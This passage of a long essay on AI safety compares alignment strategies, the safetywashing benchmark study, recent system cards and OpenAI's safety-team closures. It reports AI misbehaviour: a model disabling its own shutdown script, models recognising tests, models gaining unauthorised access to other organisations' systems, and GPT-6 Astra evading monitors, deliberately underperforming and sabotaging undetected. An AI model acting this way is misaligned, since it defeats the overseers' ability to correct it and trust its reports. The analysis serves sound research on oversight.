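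This is an unusually clear example of false assurance in AI, and the researchers could discover and partly correct it because they had a real model that behaved this way. Leike thinks that recognizing tests explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models. He says that the company later removed training data that had made another model, Opus 4.5, especially good at spotting tests, and that the model became less misaligned as well. That is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading, though it comes from the company that makes the models.

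Tests on real systems can also correct false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Nanda's argument supports working on a fault in a current model only when the fault resembles a future danger, and few product fixes meet that standard. Google DeepMind also warns that researchers can succeed at the task and miss the danger. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail against a model that deceives strategically. When no good test exists yet, the team would usually wait for more capable models. A commenter on *A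 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what theirs would change.

Hubinger's position falls between Nanda's and the 2026 post's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he writes that most current models are pretty well aligned, but that this is weak evidence about the hard cases. People can still read what today's models do and recognise bad behaviour, but they will lose that advantage with systems whose work is too complex to check. He wants researchers to build "model organisms", models with a deliberate fault, so that they can practise on something close to the future problem while knowing the right answer. Nanda's team uses these too, but holds such projects to a higher standard because an artificial fault may not resemble a real one.

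Leike sees progress on products as a route to aligning a superintelligence. Under his plan, people would leave that task to a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He thinks current models are getting close. Hubinger supports this plan but thinks people must work on the hard problems in the meantime, partly because they would otherwise not know what to ask the automated researcher to do. A reader of Leike's essay objected that many copies of one model might all make the same subtle mistake, whereas human scientists make different mistakes and catch one another's.

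### What would change their minds

In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned merely by learning to predict text. After nearly two more years of larger models, he lowered it to between 1 and 5%. His biggest worry in 2024, at 20 to 25%, was that training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, would produce systems that secretly seek power. Companies had done little of that training by late 2025, so the good behaviour of their products hadn't tested this worry. If they did a lot of it and researchers still found no such systems, even with tools that look inside a model, he would have reason to lower that estimate too.

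Evidence of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, would move Barak toward the opposite view. In March 2026 he called the lack of significant scheming or collusion perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it allows developers to use some models to monitor others. He writes that if models began to scheme, people would struggle even to measure alignment. Nanda's team says it would welcome a complex or theoretical method that demonstrably did better on an important task.

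A commenter on *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* proposed that critics of "product alignment" look for a method whose effect on alignment stays ahead of a system's growing capability. One test would be to fix the method in advance and apply it, without repairs, to a series of increasingly strong models. If researchers had to patch each new model by hand, success on the current one would be weak evidence of success on the next.

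The funding argument is easier to check. If a charity stopped paying for a type of product testing and companies took over the cost, the grants had been adding little. If the testing stopped instead, the companies' incentives had been too weak. Checking Dai's argument would require records of release decisions, to see whether known faults had delayed releases. Christiano and Casper could have asked people hostile to alignment research whether irritating chatbots or dismissive researchers had put them off.

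None of these tests would fully answer the objection in the 2026 post, which is that the decisive experiment may involve a system capable of defeating everyone who runs it. Researchers can learn a lot from weaker models first, but they will have to judge how far those results apply to the more powerful system before they switch it on.

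## Safety benchmarks that rise with general capability

Some safety scores go up whenever a developer trains a larger model, even if nobody has worked on safety. Advertising such a rise as progress in safety is called safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ran dozens of language models through standard tests, known as benchmarks, and found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. BP's injury rate did at least measure injuries, but a score that follows general ability may give no information about how much safety work a developer has done.

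### Turning capability into one number

The study's main results come from 26 chat models, which developers had trained to answer users. Anyone could download them, and they came from families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Ren and colleagues gave each model twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They then combined the results in three steps:

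1. They rescaled each test's scores to the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more.
2. They found the weighted mix of the twelve tests on which the models differed most. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
3. They gave each model its total on that mix as its capability score.

The smallest Qwen model scored −7.56 and the best model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85. This score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, so it summarizes general ability well, though not completely.

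For each safety benchmark, the researchers then ranked the models twice, once by capability and once by safety, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is exactly reversed. Here is how it works for five invented models and two invented safety tests:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
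|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on first safety test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank on second safety test | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Take the gap between each model's capability rank and its safety rank, square it, and add up the squares. For n models,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) / (n × (n² − 1)).

With five models, the denominator is 5 × 24, or 120. On the first test, only D and E swap places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On the second test, they add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could predict the first safety ranking almost perfectly but would predict the second poorly.

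Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. A safety benchmark that correlates with general ability at 0.8 is therefore about as closely related to it as those two maths sections are to each other.

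With only 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.39 or below −0.39 about one time in twenty, even if safety and capability were unrelated. Eight of the 26 are different sizes of the same Qwen model, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The very high and very low figures are reliable enough, but the difference between a benchmark at 0.35 and one at 0.45 means little.

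### Which scores rose and which fell

The researchers reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model. These are their main results for chat models:

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising what is morally right | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
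| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
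| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. That is why the two are on a list of safety tests, even though they look out of place there.

In the results, moral knowledge improves with capability but moral behaviour does not. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a wrong act, and more capable models are better at that. MACHIAVELLI tests how a model behaves when a game rewards it for harming others, and more capable models did somewhat worse. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction tentatively, since they think people should measure how each benchmark relates to capability rather than guess from its description.

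The results for accident-focused work are mixed, and general progress would have fixed only some of the everyday faults. More capable models repeated fewer falsehoods, so a developer could expect some improvement from training larger models. But more capable models were not clearly less biased, and they flattered users more. In an extra test of whether models follow simple rules, the correlation with general capability was 0.42 for straightforward cases and only 0.16 when a user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule.

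As models improved, they gave fewer false answers but also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Someone who took the falling error rate to mean that models were becoming less dangerous would have been wrong, at least about misuse. The WMDP figure is less remarkable than it looks, because the benchmark tests knowledge of hazardous subjects and counts correct answers against a model's safety score. A model that knows more about everything will therefore almost automatically do worse. WMDP also measures only what a model knows, which a developer's safeguards may stop users from accessing.

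Whether a score correlates with capability sometimes depends on the formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Suppose one model gives every answer with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, while another gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.05 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, because it also penalises wrong answers. In the study, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

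Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on one part of the BBQ bias test as a safety result for its Gemma models. This part asks questions whose answers are plainly stated, as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Its scores have a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

### What a high correlation does and does not mean

A high correlation between a safety benchmark's scores and general capability suggests that training a larger model would have raised the score anyway, which makes the score poor evidence of extra safety effort. But the companies with the best models may also do the most safety training, in which case capability and safety would rise together without one causing the other.

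The study partly addresses this by also testing 27 base models, which developers had trained to predict text but not yet to behave well in conversation. Among these models, the correlation with capability was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.80 for GPQA. Safety training can't explain much of that, because the models had received hardly any.

A safety property that improves with general capability can still be valuable. If a better model gives fewer dangerous medical answers, patients are safer whatever the reason. The correlation matters for deciding who deserves credit and where the next researcher should work. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on faults that will remain, or get worse, as models improve. This strengthens the case against charitable grants for everyday reliability, since some of that reliability would come with better models even if no company had a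 product-safety team. But it also gives a reason to keep working on sycophancy, which is an everyday fault too.

The advice depends on how long people can wait. A fault that larger models will fix in two years can still hurt people in the meantime, and a company that sells medical advice today has to deal with the faults of its current model.

A high correlation with general capability doesn't discredit every use of a benchmark. Suppose a researcher trains a model to be more truthful and raises its TruthfulQA score from 50% to 65% without changing its general capability. General capability can't explain that gain. Much oversight research could use GPQA this way, by comparing methods of supervision on the same model, so it seems a little harsh to call the whole area "highly liable" to safetywashing on the basis of question-answering scores. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to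 stop controlling for general capability once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early research on image recognition in bad conditions used measures that adjusted for general capability, but later researchers drifted away from them.

A low correlation with general capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety well either, since a test that gave models random marks would also have a correlation near zero. The paper makes this point about the bias tests. It also leaves out areas such as hidden backdoors in models because they had no well-established benchmarks.

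Some of the researchers were also judging their own work. The study shares several authors with MACHIAVELLI, which it does not class as prone to safetywashing, but also with ETHICS, which did badly, so there is no obvious favouritism.

The study bears on displacement as well as on false assurance. It suggests that researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants. If so, money meant for safety pays for work that companies already have strong reasons to do. The study also suggests that people accept research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Both claims are plausible, but the study measured models, not grants, so it doesn't show how much money has been diverted. It also doesn't show that developers mean to mislead anyone, since a team could easily pick TruthfulQA because its name sounds right.

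### Two model launches in September 2026

The study's models are old and much weaker than those sold today. Two recent documents allow a rough comparison with newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports the company's pre-release tests of the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. The table compares each model with its predecessor (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, respectively) and groups the results by the kind of harm they mainly concern.

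| Model | Result | Concerns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Harmless replies to single requests | Everyday harm | Slightly worse |
| Opus 5.5 | Child safety and mental health | Everyday harm | About the same |
| Opus 5.5 | Resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it reads | Both | As good or better |
| Opus 5.5 | Long conversations about biological weapons | Catastrophe | Safer |
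| Opus 5.5 | Skill at cyberattacks | Catastrophe | As high or higher |
| Astra | Destructive actions at work, such as losing data | Everyday harm | Fewer |
| Astra | Limits for users under 18 | Everyday harm | More consistent |
| Astra | Resisting jailbreaks | Both | Better |
| Astra | Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | Both | About half as many flags |
| Astra | Skill at cyberattacks | Catastrophe | Higher |
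| Astra | Ease of monitoring its written reasoning | Catastrophe | Worse |

For both models, results on everyday harms changed differently from results on catastrophic risks. Opus 5.5 stayed roughly level on everyday harms and became safer in conversations about biological weapons, while its hacking skills stayed high or grew. Astra improved on everyday harms but became better at hacking and harder to monitor.

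#### Claude Opus 5.5

Opus 5.5 is considerably more capable than Opus 5, but its harmlessness scores didn't rise across the board, as they should have if everyday safety simply followed capability. On some measures there may be no room left to improve. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, noted that this earlier model refused only 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context. But that can't explain why some results got worse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often, perhaps because a more helpful model is more helpful to everyone, including malicious users.

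Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release, as "very low". Six days after that card came out, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth case, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

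Opus 5.5 then got the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, but the company kept the rating at "low". This counts against a charge of false assurance, because a company that trusted its behaviour scores too much would have been tempted to return the rating to "very low".

The rating does depend partly on behaviour, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment tests. This reasoning uses what people have observed to judge a danger they haven't observed. The argument also relies on models being unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and on safeguards that would probably limit the harm. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

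Catastrophic risk is also harder to measure. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the July card, thezvi complained that models had maxed out Anthropic's tests of autonomy, leaving the company "going on vibes". Readers may then give too much weight to the everyday scores just because they are more exact.

The publicity was more one-sided than the system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) opens with the model's performance and its 40% lower running cost. Its introduction then reports the audit result and says that the model is much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse. It says the testing "still has limits", but doesn't mention that the model refused malicious requests less often or that the risk rating had been better in July. In the trade press, Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) followed a similar order,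 describing long coding jobs and savings first and the safeguards for sensitive work towards the end. The system card does not give false assurance, but someone who read only the launch post's introduction could be falsely reassured.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces the model as the world's most intelligent and most aligned. The headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) repeats the company's claim to have reached artificial general intelligence. By contrast, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* argues that the more important details are in OpenAI's safety disclosures.

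Those disclosures are frank. The safety overview begins by stating that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The overview also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

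As with many of the benchmarks in the 2024 safetywashing study, Astra's better everyday results may reflect greater general capability rather than safety work. OpenAI says it improved alignment by changing the training data and how it graded the model in training. But Astra is also far more capable than its predecessor, and the overview has no comparison that separates the two causes. A stronger model might lose less data because it misunderstands fewer instructions. Astra's resistance to jailbreaks is better evidence of deliberate work, since more capable models in the 2024 study did not resist them better.

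According to the change log for the full system card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, on 22 September because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. It also updated some of the alignment tests that day.

OpenAI comes closest to false assurance when it qualifies its warning that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that its alignment tests show Astra to be less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. But an ability to evade monitors may also affect those test results. OpenAI's main evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Suppose the older model misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. If Astra also misbehaved in 100 but hid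 it better, so that the monitor caught only 40, the number of flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour.

That is probably not the whole explanation, because the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. The overview also acknowledges the decline in monitoring and calls for ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. Still, the number of flags is weaker evidence for Astra than it would be for a model easier to monitor. OpenAI could find out how much weaker by having people examine a random sample of the tasks its monitor did not flag.

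## OpenAI's catastrophic-risk teams, 2023 to 2026

In August 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI published its warnings about GPT-6 Astra, the company had to deny that it had closed the team that assesses such dangers. It had closed three other teams with related jobs since 2024. These closures are an example of accident-focused work diverting effort from catastrophic risk only if that work received the people and computing power the teams lost. Those resources could also have gone to products, or to the same catastrophic-risk work elsewhere in the company.

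### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that OpenAI had no way of doing this, because its existing methods relied on human supervision and people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. To check its methods, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

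Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, led the team with Jan Leike. The company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", compute being the computing power needed to train and run models. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, though later reports describe it as a promise to the Superalignment team.

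The announcement described the new team as an addition to existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on problems such as bias and disinformation. As described, the plan did not require OpenAI to cut either kind of safety work to support the other.

The team doesn't seem to have received much of the promised compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got far less through the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for more. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

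How far this fell short depends on what the promise meant, which one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and therefore owed the team 20. If it meant to supply 5 a year, the team should have had a little over 4 when it closed ten and a half months later. But the source said the promise could also have meant 1 or 2 units a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that schedule, 1 or 2 units a year would have been enough to keep the promise up to that point, but the team closed before the fourth year.

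The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes his statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

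### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness policy team studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reports that he thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

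OpenAI then broke up the team. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Some other projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage soon left as well, believing it would be easier to pursue safe AGI outside the company.

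Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had named Joshua Achiam as the leader of Mission Alignment a month earlier, on 25 September 2024. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist". Gizmodo dates the closure to February 2026 and reports that Achiam resigned that July.

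Neither team did catastrophic-risk work in the narrow sense. AGI Readiness also covered economics, and the second team's job of promoting the company's mission was at least partly communication. Their closures are therefore weaker evidence than Superalignment's. Still, any project that moved from the first team to the second lost its team twice in about sixteen months.

### Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to test whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe and to plan safeguards. The team dealt with the models OpenAI was building and releasing, unlike Superalignment, which focused on systems that did not yet exist. Its first framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

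The team changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare applications team.

When Obsolete asked about this, a company spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, had taken over its governance, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI published a revised framework the same day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was happy with the update overall but noticed that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

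In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called this "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (models speeding up the development of better models). All of them reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The company gave the same statement to several outlets, including ETV Bharat, which published *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

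In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for the article's earlier version and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) also added the denial to an article that had repeated the Financial Times's original report, but noted that the newspaper had not withdrawn it.

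In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. The accounts differ only on whether those people still form a team, which outsiders can't easily check. The arrangement the spokesperson described in April 2025 also sounds much like the one the Financial Times reported sixteen months later. If they are the same, the most important change may have happened well before the one that made the news.

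### Who gained?

Obsolete, Gizmodo and other outlets reported what several leaders of these teams did next:

| Leader | Team | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Superalignment | Left OpenAI |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | Left OpenAI, now at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | AGI Readiness | Left OpenAI |
| Joshua Achiam | Mission Alignment | Became chief futurist, then left OpenAI |
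| Aleksander Mądry | Preparedness | Moved to research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Preparedness | Moved to healthcare applications at OpenAI |

Four of the six leaders left the company. Of the other two, one went to capability research and the other to a healthcare product. None went to a team that makes chatbots less harmful, although the healthcare product does need accurate answers. Leaders may not be typical, and OpenAI has not published where the 25 members of Superalignment went.

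Many people in less senior roles left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He thought the company was increasingly marginalising them. Other organisations may have gained from these departures. Leike still works on alignment at Anthropic, so his departure reduced OpenAI's effort on catastrophic risk but not necessarily the world's.

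#### Accident-focused safety

Some evidence, mostly statements by OpenAI's leaders, suggests that accident-focused safety gained attention. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. In October 2025 the company said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests of new models. That December, Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a new head of Preparedness, and he mentioned models' effect on mental health as well as their growing ability to find security flaws.

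Altman's post shows that he had mental health in mind when he advertised for a head of Preparedness, but not that anyone on the team worked on it. If the new head had spent months on distressed ChatGPT users, that would have been displacement in the strict sense. The job advertisement, however, gave cyber and biological risks as its examples. The three areas that OpenAI listed in August 2026 include neither mental health nor persuasion, which was probably the part of the 2023 framework closest to everyday harm. The team's formal remit therefore seems to have become narrower.

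Leaders of other safety work also left. Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, left in November 2024. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in the summer of 2026. If everyday safety work had been taking resources from catastrophic-risk work, the people leading it might have been more likely to stay, though people leave jobs for many reasons.

#### Products and revenue

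The evidence that products gained is stronger. Leike, who had run one of the teams, explicitly blamed products. The rejected requests for compute are at least consistent with his account, since a chip training a new product can't run an alignment experiment at the same time.

Later reports describe similar pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson suggested this description was unfair. Dataconomy reported that Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in December 2025 telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Brockman was assembling new leaders, hoping to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

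This pressure affected more than safety. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, and gave its image team few resources, because Altman wanted fewer "side quests". Small safety teams may have lost out for the same reason as unprofitable products. Improving ChatGPT presumably also meant making it more reliable, so some product work may have been accident-focused work that OpenAI expected to pay for itself. Even if this displaced catastrophic-risk work, the motive would be sales, which a company with no interest in everyday safety would share.

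None of Kahn's sources said where the compute denied to the team went, and office politics may explain part of the refusal. In November 2023 Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire Altman, who soon returned. Five sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that, and that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for it successfully. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

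OpenAI's leaders may also have become less worried about catastrophe, or less interested in this way of preventing it. A Lawfare article suggested that the best explanation seemed to be that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. In the New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, Altman said his "vibes" were at odds with much traditional thinking about AI safety. Some prominent researchers would have welcomed such a change. Fortune reported in 2024 that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun all thought the attention to AI's threat to humanity was overblown.

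#### Ordinary development

Third, much of the work may have continued inside the teams that build models. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. In July 2026 the company put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

This explanation fits Preparedness well. In September 2026 OpenAI still assessed Astra for catastrophic risks and gave it the company's highest rating for cyber danger, an inconvenient result for a model it was about to sell. OpenAI also did not always give in to commercial pressure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported a costly pause after the Hugging Face attack.

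The explanation is less convincing for Superalignment's long-term research. When the New Yorker asked to interview people working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One remark is poor evidence of what a whole company does, but it suggests that OpenAI no longer treated existential safety as a distinct job, even if some of the old team's members still worked on parts of it. Work on assessing current models seems to have survived the reorganisations better than work on preparing for much more powerful ones.

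### Separate or integrated safety teams

OpenAI argues for integration because people learn about safety from the models they are building and using. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, has argued that combining research with deployment makes the science better because feedback arrives sooner. In his memo about the July 2026 merger, he gave the more practical reason that OpenAI was training models much faster, with far less time between releases, so the demands on safety kept growing. A separate team that sees a model only at the end may have a few days to find a fault, whereas someone who works on its training can fix the cause.

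Some outside AI safety experts agreed, telling The Information that separating Superalignment from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The team's history gives this view some support. The team had to ask other executives for compute, and it had little other bargaining power once its best-connected member lost influence.

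Critics reply that integrated staff may each see only part of the danger. After the Preparedness change, Constantin wrote, "no single team now holds the whole picture". Suppose one group finds that a model can break into poorly defended servers, and another finds that it can run useful AI experiments without help. Each result might fall just below the level that requires extra safeguards. But a model with both abilities might steal the computing power it needs to improve itself, and staff would notice this risk only if someone compared the two results.

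OpenAI could answer that comparing them is Jain's job, since all three research leaders report to her, and that the Safety Advisory Group also looks across subjects. This is reasonable if they have enough time and authority. But Jain became interim head of safety systems only in July 2026, and Sandhini Agarwal, who was running the advisory group in 2025, left the same month. If the head of safety also handles ChatGPT's everyday failures, those may take up her attention because they happen more often. Something similar happened with OSHA's inspectors before Texas City. This could divert attention from catastrophic risk at OpenAI even if the company moves no one off a catastrophic-risk team.

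A separate team doesn't guarantee that staff know what safety work is being done either. In 2025 a former employee told Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that they could never tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. A new team would not have solved that without better records and someone with the power to demand them.

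Critics also object to who is in charge. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* points out that Glaese reports to Chen, whose main job is research. The person who has to settle a dispute over a release may therefore also want the model to succeed. But moving safety staff to a separate department would not remove that problem if its head still answered to an executive with sales targets. After Texas City, the Baker Panel recommended an independent monitor who reported to BP's board.

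OpenAI has a board committee on safety and security. Altman was a member when it began in May 2024, which gave critics reason to doubt its independence. By that September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. A committee like this could provide the overall view that critics want, as long as staff bring it bad news directly. A company can therefore put safety researchers on every development team and still give someone outside those teams the power to stop a release.

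### How much one company can prove

OpenAI's history shows that a developer can promise resources for catastrophic-risk work and then provide far less, and that it can earn credit for safety without doing much accident-focused work. The 20% pledge made OpenAI look serious about superintelligence, but for most of a year nobody outside the company could check whether the company was keeping it.

But there is little evidence that work on everyday accidents has displaced work on catastrophic risk. No public source gives the staff figures needed to estimate the rate of displacement. OpenAI's compute records would also help, because they might show whether the chips Superalignment asked for went to new models, ChatGPT's users or everyday safety tests.

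Many of the people who described these events were unhappy with them. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing jobs or shares, and several accounts come from people who had resigned. They may still be right, and their agreement about the compute is hard to dismiss. But staff who left contentedly, or who thought the old teams achieved little, had less reason to talk to reporters, so their views may be underrepresented.

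OpenAI may also be unusual. The failed attempt to remove its chief executive, its exceptionally popular product and its planned share sale could each have unsettled its safety teams. One company's reorganisations can show that catastrophic-risk teams are vulnerable to commercial pressure, but finding out whether accident-focused work generally grows at their expense requires figures from many employers and funders.

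## Who staffs and pays for which safety work

Defenders of accident-focused work often argue that it and catastrophic-risk work have separate staff and budgets. If so, it can displace little catastrophic-risk work. Checking this would require figures that break safety work down by type of harm and source of funding. The leading AI companies don't release such figures, so outsiders have counted job titles and publications. Grants are easier to trace because funders announce them.

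### Counting the staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) reported an estimate that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was a little under 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. The estimate came from Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from the web, which Olson turned to after the big developers declined to say how many safety staff they employed. Mint also ran the full column, under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

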